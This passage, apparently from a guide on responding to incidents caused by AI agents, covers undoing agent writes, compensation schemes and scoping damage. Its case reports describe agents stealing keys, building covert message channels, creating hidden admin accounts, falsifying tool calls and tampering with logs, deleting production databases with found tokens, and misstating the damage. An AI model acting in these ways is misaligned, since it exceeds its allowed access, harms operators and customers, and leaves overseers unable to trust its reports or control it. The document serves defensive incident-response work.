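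The longest delay involved OpenAI's own server. On July 13, agents stole the key the server uses to sign access tokens, and they left key material and related code in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. On July 19, in a separate evaluation, agents based on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access, without needing any access the first group had kept. Replacing the signing key would have made the material useless, but OpenAI did not yet know about the theft.

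Deleting the store would have been a weaker remedy because it would have left the agents' habit of using such channels in place. Rebuilding the server on July 6 had erased an earlier message board, but agents created a new one on July 8. OpenAI says the models had been in training while the earlier board existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in some cases. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for the board.

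The investigators could not trace every exchange. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the server, but agents also exchanged files on outside services. The transcripts available to the investigators cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If each hand-off independently had a 10% chance of being missing, a chain of three would be complete only about 73% of the time. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them, but opened far fewer. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently as small tests.

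Wijk and colleagues could not read millions of words, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. About 5% of the agents involved were instances of the same model. They say that Sol made errors they did not notice for some time, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. Their message counts are probably reliable because they come largely from simple pattern matching, but their accounts of what particular agents intended should be treated with more caution.

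### What B still has after the operator stops A

At 10:26 B has the summary in its context and copies of 30 e-mails in its outbox. If the operator only adds a warning to B's log, B will save its note at 10:28 and C will read it at 10:40. Xie and colleagues tested a similar situation with false claims. Their full defence breaks each message into single claims, checks them and blocks those that fail. In its strictest mode, it kept about 94% of final results free of the false claim. In a separate test, the software still checked every claim but didn't block any, and 3.1% of final results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

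Stopping B at 10:26 would prevent both the note and the call list. It would also interrupt every other mailing, so an operator might hesitate, especially since B has broken none of its own rules. A narrower measure is to restart B with an empty context. That removes the summary but not the outbox, and B can still receive the data again, because a customer who replies to its e-mail will probably quote it, including the address, and B will read the reply.

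The operator can avoid this by blocking the data instead of the copy. A check before each tool call could hold any message, note or hand-off that mentions one of the 30 customers, whichever agent proposes it. B could then continue its other work, and C would never receive the list. The check works here because names and e-mail addresses are easy to match. It would be much less effective if A had passed on only a conclusion, such as advice to contact customers in a certain town first, because B could follow that advice without naming anyone from the summary.

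## Writes to external systems and what can be undone

In the invented example, agent A changes 25 records in the partner company's database at 10:05. Revoking A's credential at 10:26 doesn't reverse any of those changes. Somebody may be able to restore the records, but how well that works depends on what A wrote and what other people and programs have done with it since.

### Four classes of writes

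| Class | Example | What remains after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | An agent overwrites a document in storage that keeps old versions | Log entries |
| Offset only by a compensating action | An agent charges a customer's card by mistake | A charge and a refund on the statement, and a few days without the money |
| Irreversible | An agent e-mails a price list to a competitor | The competitor's knowledge of the prices |
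| Latent | An agent saves a faulty script that another program runs every night | Nothing, if somebody removes the script before it runs |

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, cites a definition from research on automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition works for a planner that acts alone, but in a shared database other people can change the data between the write and the repair. A repair that would have worked at first may fail 20 minutes later.

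A write can move from one class to another without any further action by the agent. A wrong delivery address is restorable until the warehouse prints the label. After that, someone has to redirect the parcel, a compensating action that costs money, and once a stranger has opened it, the mistake can't be undone.

Some writes are irreversible as soon as they happen. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) calls actions such as dispensing money or firing a missile "real" and leaves them out of its theory.

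### Writes that wait for somebody to use them

A late alert can still prevent all the harm only if the write is latent. Such writes had very different outcomes in three cases from 2026.

During the July attack, OpenAI's agents also tampered with the company's store of container images, which are packaged copies of programs with the files they need to run. Beginning on July 9, agents got OpenAI's software server to store an image of their own under the name of a trusted one. A test machine that started up and requested the trusted image could have received theirs and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image. If the company's logs didn't record every download, however, they could have missed one.

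On July 13, agents changed a private code repository at Hugging Face and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for people to review before it joins the main code. Opening it triggered the repository's automated checks, which ran code that sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged or released the change, and the proposal is now closed, but deleting it could not undo the signal. Keeping a change as a draft is therefore safe only if no software acts on drafts.

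The third write spread further. According to Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report on Anthropic's disclosure, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a misconfigured evaluation, and the package ran on 15 systems. Withdrawing a package stops new installations, but installed copies remain until each machine's owner removes them.

The number of people or programs that use a latent write usually grows with time. If ten machines an hour fetch a substituted image, removing it after one hour leaves about ten machines to examine, and removing it after eight hours leaves about eighty.

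Finding every latent write is also harder than removing one. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers that agents had created. They then began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, presumably because they couldn't be sure they had found everything the agents had planted. Agents had left key material on the server on July 13 that others used six days later, which would have justified that caution.

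### Why a rollback stops at the partner's boundary

Databases have had an undo function for decades. A program groups several changes into a transaction, and the database logs the old values. The changes become permanent when the program commits the transaction, but if the program aborts it, the database restores the old values from the log.

The operator's database can roll back changes only to its own data. When A updates a record at the partner, A's tool sends a web request. The partner's software opens a transaction in the partner's database, commits it and replies that the update succeeded. Nothing the operator later does to its own database affects that commit. Rolling back the operator's database can even make matters worse. If A's tool noted the update there as part of the transaction being rolled back, the rollback deletes the note but leaves the partner's record changed.

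The partner could restore its whole database from a backup made just before 10:05. But if it receives 600 legitimate updates an hour, restoring it at 10:26 would erase about 210 of them to fix 25 bad ones.

In principle, one transaction can cover both companies' databases. With two-phase commit, each database prepares its changes and reports that it is ready, and all commit only when a coordinator tells them to. But the partner would have to keep the records locked while A worked on its task, and few companies would let another company's agent tie up their records that way. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, cite earlier arguments that such transactions are unsuitable for long-running business processes and very large systems.

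The locks keep other programs from reading a value before the transaction that wrote it commits. If a program reads the value and the transaction then aborts, the database has to abort that program's transaction too, and then every transaction that read its results. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz call these cascading aborts. Compensation is a way to undo a transaction after others have read its results, without aborting all of their work.

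### Sagas and the 25 records

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, $T_1, \ldots, T_n$. Each commits by itself, so other programs can work in between. Each $T_i$ also has a compensating transaction $C_i$, which makes up for it. The system guarantees that one of two sequences takes place:

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1 \quad (j < n)$$

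Suppose an agent books a flight ($T_1$), then a hotel ($T_2$), and then fails to book a car. The system cancels the hotel ($C_2$) and then the flight ($C_1$). It cancels in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount for arriving on that flight, cancelling the flight first could change the hotel's price before the system cancels that booking too.

All of A's updates succeeded, so an ordinary saga would have ended normally at $T_{25}$. The operator finds out only later that A should never have made them. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz also describe transactions that appeared correct when they committed but turn out to be mistakes for reasons outside the system.

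Suppose each update replaced a delivery address, and customer numbers overlap between the two regions, so A gave 25 of the partner's customers somebody else's address. At 10:27 the partner agrees to run $C_{25}, \ldots, C_1$, each of which writes an old address back. (This already assumes that somebody kept the old addresses.)

| Records | What happened after 10:05 | Effect of writing the old address back |
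|---|---|---|
| 18 | Nothing | The record is correct again |
| 4 | The partner's staff entered a newer address | An outdated address replaces the newer one |
| 3 | The warehouse printed a delivery label | The record is correct, but a parcel is on its way to a stranger |

To protect the four newer addresses, each $C_i$ can first check whether the record still contains the address A wrote, and leave the record alone if it doesn't. This check cannot detect the three parcels, because reading a record does not change it. To find them, somebody has to search the partner's logs for everything that read the 25 records, which is possible only if the partner logs reads. Without that search, the operator would count 21 successful restorations and miss the three parcels, which are the most urgent cases.

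Korth and colleagues give a precise test for whether a compensation has removed every trace of the original transaction. Let $S$ be the starting state and $X$ the full history, which contains the original transaction, the transactions that depended on it, and the compensation. The compensation is sound if there is some history $Y$, made up of the dependent transactions alone, for which:

$$X(S) = Y(S)$$

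Korth and colleagues give the example of a flight with 100 seats, where customers have reserved 95 and the airline has rejected ten requests. A transaction reserves the last five seats, another customer asks for three, and the system rejects the request. The first transaction then turns out to be a mistake, and a compensation cancels it. The flight again has 95 reservations, but now 11 rejections. Without the mistake, it would have had 98 reservations and ten rejections. Korth and colleagues call this result unsound but intuitively acceptable. The airline would probably agree, though the customer who was refused three seats may not.

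They also prove that a compensation is sound if its operations commute with those of the dependent transactions, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. If A wrongly adds 5 to a stock count and a colleague then adds 3, subtracting 5 still gives the right total. Addresses don't work this way, because each update replaces the whole value. An operator can therefore make later repairs easier by having its agents record changes as additions and subtractions where possible. This helps only if no person or system bases a decision on the wrong total in the meantime, as the airline's system did when it rejected the customer.

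Delay also makes the repair less effective. The warehouse used three of the 25 records within 22 minutes. If it kept using the same share of the remaining records every 22 minutes, it would have used about 23 after eight hours, and restoring the records would then fix very little.

A's software can no longer run the compensation, because the operator revoked A's credential at 10:26 and with it the access needed to write the old addresses back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running across many tasks, found no work that measures how well agents' side effects can be rolled back after the agents' authority has lapsed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy that permits an action should automatically permit its compensation. This is sensible as long as the permission belongs to a separate recovery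 program, since giving A its access back to clean up would reopen the exposure window.

### Undo systems built for agents

Few agent systems have any way to undo their work. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (6%). Recent proposals mostly adapt sagas and database transactions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's whole task as a transaction that must either meet its conditions or leave no invalid side effects. For outside systems, this is more a goal than a description of what happens, and the *Five-Plane* paper says rollback is the part of its own design furthest beyond what current production software can do.

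SagaLLM, an earlier system, has a language model write in advance a compensating action for each step of a plan. According to *POLAR*, STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions and has a separate undo agent reverse them.

Perera and colleagues built RAC, which works from a log of what the agent actually did:

1. Software around the agent records every tool call and its result.
2. When a call fails, RAC retries it, and then looks for an alternative tool.
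3. If neither works, RAC uses the log to sort the completed calls so that each one comes before the calls it depended on.
4. For each call, it looks up the compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes the inputs it needs, such as the confirmation number, from the log.
5. It runs the compensations and tells the agent what it has undone.

RAC can get a tool's compensating tools from the developer's settings or from that tool's description. If neither lists one, RAC uses a language model to find one.

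In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people one by one. The simulation always rejected the third booking, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Perera and colleagues ran each system three times.

| System | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
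| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC's lead in this test is weak evidence. If RAC and an ordinary agent were equally likely to succeed, and two of their six runs succeeded, RAC would get both successes one time in five. The failures are more informative, because cancelling two flights is about as simple as a compensation gets, yet every system failed with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations for that model's weaker results, but they also say that firm conclusions need more data. RAC and SagaLLM both did well on easier customer-service tasks. In the airline tasks, for example, each succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent.

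Compensations can also do damage. In a scheduling test with a permanent machine failure and no limits on cost, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it, so the developers' version might behave differently. The unnecessary compensations wasted only time and money in this simulation, but in a real booking system each one could cancel something a customer wanted.

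If RAC finds no compensating tool for a call, it treats the call as having no side effects. A price lookup usually has no compensating tool because there is nothing to undo, and sending an e-mail has none because nobody can undo it, so RAC would skip both. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it may be tolerable when a booking fails halfway. After a violation, an incident responder should assume the opposite and list any call without a compensating tool as possible permanent damage until somebody has checked it.

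These systems also react mainly to errors, and A's updates produced none. RAC can look for other problems, but only those a developer has thought to describe in a prompt.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the need for compensation by holding writes back until the end of a task. When the agent changes a file, Cordon makes the change in a temporary copy that only the agent can read. When the agent sends a message or updates an outside service, Cordon holds the request in an outbox. It also records which results the agent derived from which sources. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task against the policies, then either releases everything it approves or discards the copy and cancels the requests.

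In one test case, a clean-up command would delete many files in a folder the agent is allowed to use. A check on the command alone could pass it because the folder is permitted. Cordon checks the full list of pending deletions, which exceeds the policy's limit, and discards it before any real file is deleted.

| | Risky workflows stopped in time (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 |
| Stand-ins for existing defences | 14 |
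| Cordon | 45 |

The adapted versions of existing defences missed 26 of the other cases and detected five only after the effect had occurred. Chen and colleagues did not test the original products, and they designed the 45 workflows around the weaknesses that Cordon addresses. The comparison therefore shows that Cordon works as intended, but not how much better than existing defences it would do in ordinary use.

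Cordon's rollbacks took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, but they only discarded local changes that nobody outside the task had seen. The figure doesn't cover repairs to a partner's database. According to Chen and colleagues, once Cordon has released an effect to the outside world, it can only keep a record for audit or compensation. If a violation passes the check at the end of the task and a monitor finds it five minutes later, it is just as hard to undo as it would be without Cordon.

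*Atomix* (2026) likewise separates running a tool from making its effect final. It addresses agents that try several plans at once and keep the best. If an abandoned plan has already sent an email, restoring the agent's files to an earlier state does not unsend it.

Outside services could help by stating what they can undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every reply from a service include instructions for reversing the call and a deadline for doing so. If the service relied on others, it would pass on the earliest of their deadlines. Suppose the partner can reverse an address change for 24 hours, but its courier accepts corrections for only 30 minutes. A's updates at 10:05 would then come with a deadline of 10:35, so after stopping A at 10:26, the operator would know it had nine minutes left. *NaSh* also expects that some services could undo an action but not the payment for it, and that others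 could undo nothing.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In a post on X, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent "deleted our production database and all volume-level backups in a single API call". The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the call went to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

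The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent searched local files, found an access token with broad permissions and used it to delete a storage volume, without Railway's interface asking for confirmation. Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its past behaviour is more generated text.

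An alert could not have helped, because even someone paged instantly would have had only nine seconds to respond. The backups did not help at first either, because the same call deleted them. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials do not grant access to it.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, after more than 30 hours of disruption that stopped some customers' businesses almost completely. The database therefore belonged in the restorable class, but PocketOS could not undo the disruption to its customers. Railway has since added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news.

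### Delaying the effect

Railway's delay is one of several designs that give people time to prevent a write from becoming final.

| Design | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | The write waits in a separate copy or outbox until a person or a check releases it | Everybody else works with the old data in the meantime |
| Dry run | The service reports what a call would change, without changing it | An extra call, whose answer may soon be out of date |
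| Delayed send | Messages or payments wait for a fixed time before they leave | Every legitimate one arrives late |
| Soft deletion | The service hides the data at once but erases it only weeks later | Storage, and data that a customer wanted erased stays longer |
| Versioned storage | Every write keeps the previous version | Storage, which grows with each change |

How long outgoing e-mails must be delayed depends on whether a person or an automatic freeze stops them. Agent B e-mailed 30 customers at 10:07, the alert fired at 10:12, and a person acted at 10:26. If someone has to cancel the e-mails by hand, the outbox must hold them for more than 19 minutes. If the alert freezes the outbox automatically, a little over five minutes is enough. Freezing an outbox is also much easier to reverse than stopping an agent, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. The alert concerned only Agent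 A, but the freeze must also cover B's outbox because B sent the e-mails.

Whether a delay is worth its cost can be estimated roughly. Let $p$ be the chance that a message breaks a policy, $F(h)$ the share of such violations that the operator catches within $h$ minutes, $L$ the damage from one of them, and $c$ the cost of delaying one message by a minute. The delay pays off if:

$$p \cdot F(h) \cdot L > c \cdot h$$

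Suppose one message in 10,000 breaks a policy, the operator catches half of those within 20 minutes, and each does $500 of damage. A 20-minute delay then saves 2.5 cents per message on average, so it is worthwhile if each minute of delay costs less than about an eighth of a cent. The cost may be that low for a newsletter, but not for a reply to a customer waiting on the phone. For payments with a possible loss of $50,000 each, the same delay saves $2.50 per payment, and almost any company should accept it. If the monitor rarely catches violations, $F(h)$ stays close to zero and a longer delay prevents little damage.

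Soft deletion and versioned storage are usually the best value because they slow nobody down. A company that stores full copies of a one-terabyte file and changes it daily would need about 30 extra terabytes to keep a month of versions, but for something like the partner's customer records the cost is trivial. With either design, the agent must not have permission to erase old versions or empty the recycle bin. Soft deletion does not prevent an outage. If Railway had only hidden PocketOS's database, PocketOS's software would still have stopped working, though probably for minutes or hours instead of more than a day.

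Dry runs help most when an action would affect much more than the agent expects. If the dry run lists a production database and all its backups, an agent that meant to delete one test volume might reconsider, or a simple rule might stop it. Dry runs are much less useful against A's mistake, because the list would have shown 25 ordinary address changes.

Staging suits the partner's records better. The partner could accept A's updates as pending and apply them every half hour. The operator could then have withdrawn all 25 at 10:26, unless a batch had already run. A half-hourly schedule gives 15 minutes' notice on average, so an operator that needs 21 minutes would have to ask for a minimum waiting time instead. The partner's addresses would be slightly out of date every day, and it might reasonably refuse to accept that for the sake of another company's agent. The operator can instead hold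 the updates in its own outbox without asking anyone.

None of these designs can hold back information sent in the request itself. Even a dry run at an outside service reveals what the agent is trying to do. Delays also fail when the agent needs the real result to continue, such as a hotel confirmation number that it must give to the airline. Other actions lose their value if they wait, like a trade at the current price or a warning that a system is about to fail. An agent that finds a way around the outbox can also write directly to the outside system without delay. The agent at PocketOS, for example, found a token that nobody had meant it to use.

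## What a responder must assume about the damage

At 10:26 in the invented example, the responder has just revoked agent A's credential. They know little except that the monitor flagged something at 10:12 and that A could reach a customer database, an outside address service and a partner's records. Nobody has yet discovered the 400 records, the 30 e-mails or the three parcels. The responder therefore has to keep separate estimates of the confirmed scope, which is what the evidence shows A affected, and the possible scope, which is everything A could have affected with the access and time it had.

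Five steps bring the two closer together:

1. Start the window at the earliest moment the violation could have happened. End it when somebody has verified that the agent and everything it started have stopped.
2. List every credential, tool and data store that the agent held or could read. This gives the possible scope.
3. Look for the agent's effects in the logs of the systems that received its requests.
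4. Follow the data, the other agents and any scheduled jobs outward until a complete pass finds nothing new.
5. Mark each item as confirmed, excluded or unresolved, and write down what evidence would exclude it.

Step 4 is the provenance search that led from A's records to agent C's call list.

### Where the window starts and ends

The responder should start from the last time the operator can show that the agent was behaving properly. Suppose A's current configuration went live at 08:00. The responder reads the database queries from then on, finds that A looked up only customers from its own region until 10:00, and moves the start of the window to 10:00. This takes some reading, but starting at the alert would have left out all four side effects.

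At OpenAI, a search that began with the alert of July 19 would have covered the agents' attack on OpenAI's own cluster but missed Hugging Face entirely. OpenAI's list of events begins on April 20, 90 days before that alert. Many of the early events had little to do with the July attack, but the investigators had to examine them to find that out.

A responder can easily set the end of the window too early. OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model on July 25, but the last version from the same family ran until July 29. To verify that the activity has stopped, a responder can try the revoked credential, check the queues for waiting jobs, and watch the receiving systems for new requests.

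In the example, agent B saved its note at 10:28 and C read it at 10:40. Suppose the operator then stops both agents at 10:45, deletes the note and the call list, and finishes checking at 10:50. The exposure probably ended at 10:45, but the responder should search the logs up to 10:50.

### What the agent could reach

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises responders to ask what the compromised session could reach, as well as what the attacker did. It lists the documents the agent could retrieve, the tools it could call, and the systems that trusted its output. The guide is mainly about attacks, but the list works equally well for a mistake like A's. Responders can easily forget the systems that trusted the output, which in the example include B.

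The list has to include more than the agent's official permissions, because the agent may find credentials that nobody gave it, as the one at PocketOS did. Each credential can also lead to others. At Hugging Face, an agent took a token from one compromised machine and used it to read a secret belonging to the company's access-management tool. That secret gave it a list of about 54 further destinations. A responder therefore has to repeat step 2 for every credential the agent could have read.

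Agents sometimes also give outsiders access. On July 19, OpenAI's agents created public entry points to the company's cloud network, which may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet. The possible damage then includes anything an outsider could have done through those entry points, and stopping the agents doesn't close them.

Time puts an upper limit on the possible scope. If an agent could reach $N$ records, and the receiving system accepts at most $r$ changes a minute, then in a window of $T$ minutes the agent can have changed no more than:

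$$\min(N,\; rT)$$

Suppose the partner in the example holds 9,000 records and accepts 60 changes a minute, one record at a time. Between 10:00 and 10:26, A could have changed at most 1,560 of them. The responder can give the partner this figure before anyone opens a log, but it is reliable only if the partner's software enforces the limit. A usually makes three calls a minute, but the responder can't base the maximum on that rate because A could have exceeded it.

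### What a missing log entry proves

The partner's log is the best place to look for changes to the partner's records. An entry under A's identity confirms a change, at least if nobody else had A's credential. A missing entry rules out a change only if the log was complete and the agent could not alter it.

Let $p$ be the responder's estimate, before opening the log, of the chance that the agent took some action. Let $c$ be the chance that the log would still contain an entry if it had. If there is no entry, the chance that the agent took the action anyway is:

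$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

If there is a 20% chance that the agent took a damaging action ($p = 0.2$) and the log records 99% of such actions ($c = 0.99$), finding no entry lowers the chance to about 0.25%. If the log records only half of them, the chance falls to 11%. If the agent could and would have deleted the entry, $c$ is zero and the chance stays at 20%, so the responder learns nothing from checking the log.

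Logs can be incomplete for ordinary reasons. Some record writes but not reads, some keep entries for only a week, and some cover only one of several routes into a system. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the same point about public statements on the attack. Some data may still have left a system even if the logs a company reviewed show no bulk extraction.

A responder can test a log by carrying out a harmless action of the same kind and checking that an entry appears. They can also compare two independent logs. If the operator's proxy recorded 25 update requests to the partner and the partner recorded 25 changes, an unrecorded 26th change is unlikely.

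Agents may alter the records of what they did. When OpenAI reviewed its models' past runs, it found that they sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Operators should aim to keep their own logs out of the agent's reach too, with software outside the agent's control writing them to storage whose credentials the agent cannot read.

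That separation can fail during an incident. Agents read the credentials of OpenAI's monitoring tool at 14:43 on July 19. OpenAI reports no tampering, but after that point a lack of alerts from the tool's sensors was weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

An agent can also destroy evidence by cleaning up after itself. At 17:11 that day, containers and storage volumes that agents had created disappeared from OpenAI's cluster, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Presumably the agents deleted them. A responder who counted only what was still running would have missed them.

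How much a responder must assume depends largely on preparation. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping at least the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls, the retrieval queries and the identity behind each interaction. They also warn that these logs contain personal data, and that a log the company is not legally allowed to keep is as useless as one it never collected. Their list covers only the operator's side. To get the partner's logs, A's operator would need an agreement made before the incident.

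### How Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from an outside machine on the cloud platform Modal. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. According to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes, it recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and matched them with its own platform's logs. This let the company compare what the agents had tried with what had reached its platform.

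At two minutes per action, one person would need about 587 hours, or almost 15 working weeks, to read every action. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that manual reconstruction was impractical. The company used AI agents for the analysis and finished in hours.

It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Meghnagi and colleagues advise arranging access to such a model before an incident, which seems sensible for any company that runs agents at scale.

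The count of 17,600 actions is a poor measure of damage. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed, and Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira said that every destructive call to the company's cloud services was a dry run. The count is also incomplete, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs and decoded most, but not all, of the hidden commands in them. The reconstruction is therefore much more reliable for confirming that an action happened than for ruling one out.

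Examining an object can be stronger evidence of whether an agent changed it than any log. In its first notice, on July 16, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. A company can check a package by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of a trusted copy, since even a small change produces a different fingerprint. Examining the object can't show whether an agent read it, because reading leaves it unchanged.

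That first notice also shows how to report an unresolved question. Hugging Face disclosed access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data. Eleven days later, it had determined that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat on, and some operational data about search queries.

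### Why the agent's own account is only a lead

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of the software investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin, who posted about the episode on X as it happened, wrote that the agent told him a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and said that the company had backups.

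Here the agent overstated the damage, and a user who believed it would have given up on data he could recover. An agent can just as easily understate the damage, because its context may not include what happened inside the systems it called.

Asking A is still worthwhile because it might mention a tool that nobody had put on the list, and checking that tool's log takes a few minutes. The responder should save A's context first and then question a copy that has no tools, so that the interview doesn't change the evidence or cause new side effects. The responder should not mark any item "excluded" because of an answer.

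Responders need to be equally cautious about logs written by an agent, because agents in the July attack falsified some of their tool calls. Hugging Face also had to separate real effects from decoy activity, which it could do partly because it had platform logs that the agents had not written.

### Preserve, stop, revoke

Containment has three steps, and their order matters. The responder first preserves evidence that would otherwise disappear, such as the agent's context and temporary files. The responder then stops the agent, the agents it started and their queued jobs, and finally revokes the credentials.

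A responder must not let the agent continue just to preserve evidence. Copying a large disk can take an hour, and A would make 180 more calls in that time. Suspending the machine takes seconds and often stops the program while keeping its memory available to copy. If the operator can't suspend the machine, stopping the agent should come before preserving evidence whenever the agent might still send or delete something.

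An agent that loses a credential while it is still running may look for another token, as the agent at PocketOS did. The responder should therefore stop the agent before revoking its credential, or at the same time.

Agents had stored files in a public account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. During its clean-up, OpenAI preserved the files before removing them. Otherwise, it would have lost the credentials that led it to contact Hugging Face on July 20.

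In the first hours of July 20, responders removed three kinds of things the agents had created or used:

| What responders removed | Number | What it had given the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pods (groups of containers) | 6 | A place to run programs |
| Software repositories | 311 | A way to exchange messages |
| Administrator accounts | 22 | Access that did not depend on the original credential |

They also closed two routes that agents had used to gain control of the server and the cluster. One of the administrator accounts was created at 16:48 on July 19 and existed until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders had begun to stop the test. Anyone who still had its password could have used it in that time.

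The three numbers count only what responders found and removed, so they don't show that the environment was clean. OpenAI started rebuilding the cluster, and erased and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised. It initially blocked outgoing network traffic from all workloads in that research environment, and later removed the software server from the environment.

### Why a revoked token may still work

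Many systems give a program a temporary access token after it presents its credential. With some tokens, the receiving service checks every request with the issuer, so revocation takes effect at once. Other tokens contain the holder's name and permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature. The service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if someone has revoked the credential.

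If the last token was issued at time $t$ and lasts for $L$ minutes, the agent can keep using it until $t + L$. In the invented example, every system refused A's requests from 10:26. If the partner had instead accepted signed tokens that last an hour, and A had received its last one at 10:20, A could have kept changing records until 11:20. To end the changes sooner, the operator would have had to stop A's program or ask the partner to block A by name.

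Shorter token lifetimes reduce the problem. With five-minute tokens, A's access would have ended by 10:31 at the latest, though A would need a new token at least twelve times an hour. By contrast, on July 9 OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for the company's software server that were valid for a year. Those tokens gave only anonymous access, and later attempts to gain administrator rights with that method failed, but the tokens would have stayed valid through almost any investigation.

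A stolen signing key is worse still, because its holder can make new tokens. The issuer has no record of them, so nobody can revoke them one by one. Replacing the key invalidates them all but also invalidates every legitimate token, so programs across the company have to log in again.

### Should everything reachable count as compromised?

Some responders treat everything the agent could reach as compromised. Others limit the response to what the evidence shows. The first approach rarely misses damage, but it can lead responders to shut down healthy systems and alarm people whose data the agent never touched. The second is less disruptive but relies on logs that may be incomplete.

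It helps to decide item by item. Let $q$ be the chance that an item is compromised, $M$ the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and $R$ the cost of responding. Treating the item as compromised pays off if:

$$qM > R$$

Suppose a stolen database password could cause $500,000 of damage and costs $200 to replace (both figures are invented). The operator should replace it if the chance of theft is above 1 in 2,500. A responder will rarely have logs good enough to show that the chance is lower than that, so it makes little sense to spend a day investigating whether the agent read the password.

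Suppose notifying a customer costs $2, including the worry it causes, and prevents $20 of harm if the data really got out. The notice is then worth sending only if the chance that the data got out is above 10%. If A's database holds records on 12,000 customers outside its region, notifying all of them would mean sending 11,600 letters about records that A never read. A good query log should rule those records out.

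Secrets also need the stricter rule because a copy stays useful to anyone who finds it. The attack on Hugging Face depended on 14 user credentials that were in a public dataset and still worked. The agents later put some of the company's own secrets, in encrypted form, where other people could download them. Replacing a secret makes even undiscovered copies useless, whereas a responder who assumes a customer's address was exposed can do little beyond notifying the customer.

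However, if each of the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI took 15 minutes to replace, one person would need about six weeks to replace them all. Any replacement can also break a forgotten program that still uses the old secret. Operators should begin with signing keys and administrator credentials, since these give access to the rest.

Hugging Face used both rules. It revoked the credentials it knew were affected, then began a wider rotation as a precaution and advised all users to replace their tokens. But it planned to contact customers about their data only if the attack had affected them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential rotation among the measures that worked. That is plausible, but one incident can't show how well a narrower rotation would have worked.

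The stricter rule may also discourage people from raising an alarm. If every declared incident causes a company-wide outage, the person on call has a strong reason to decide that an alert is nothing serious. A company that wants early reports should therefore make the first response minimally disruptive, for example by suspending one agent and its outbox.

### What published guidance recommends

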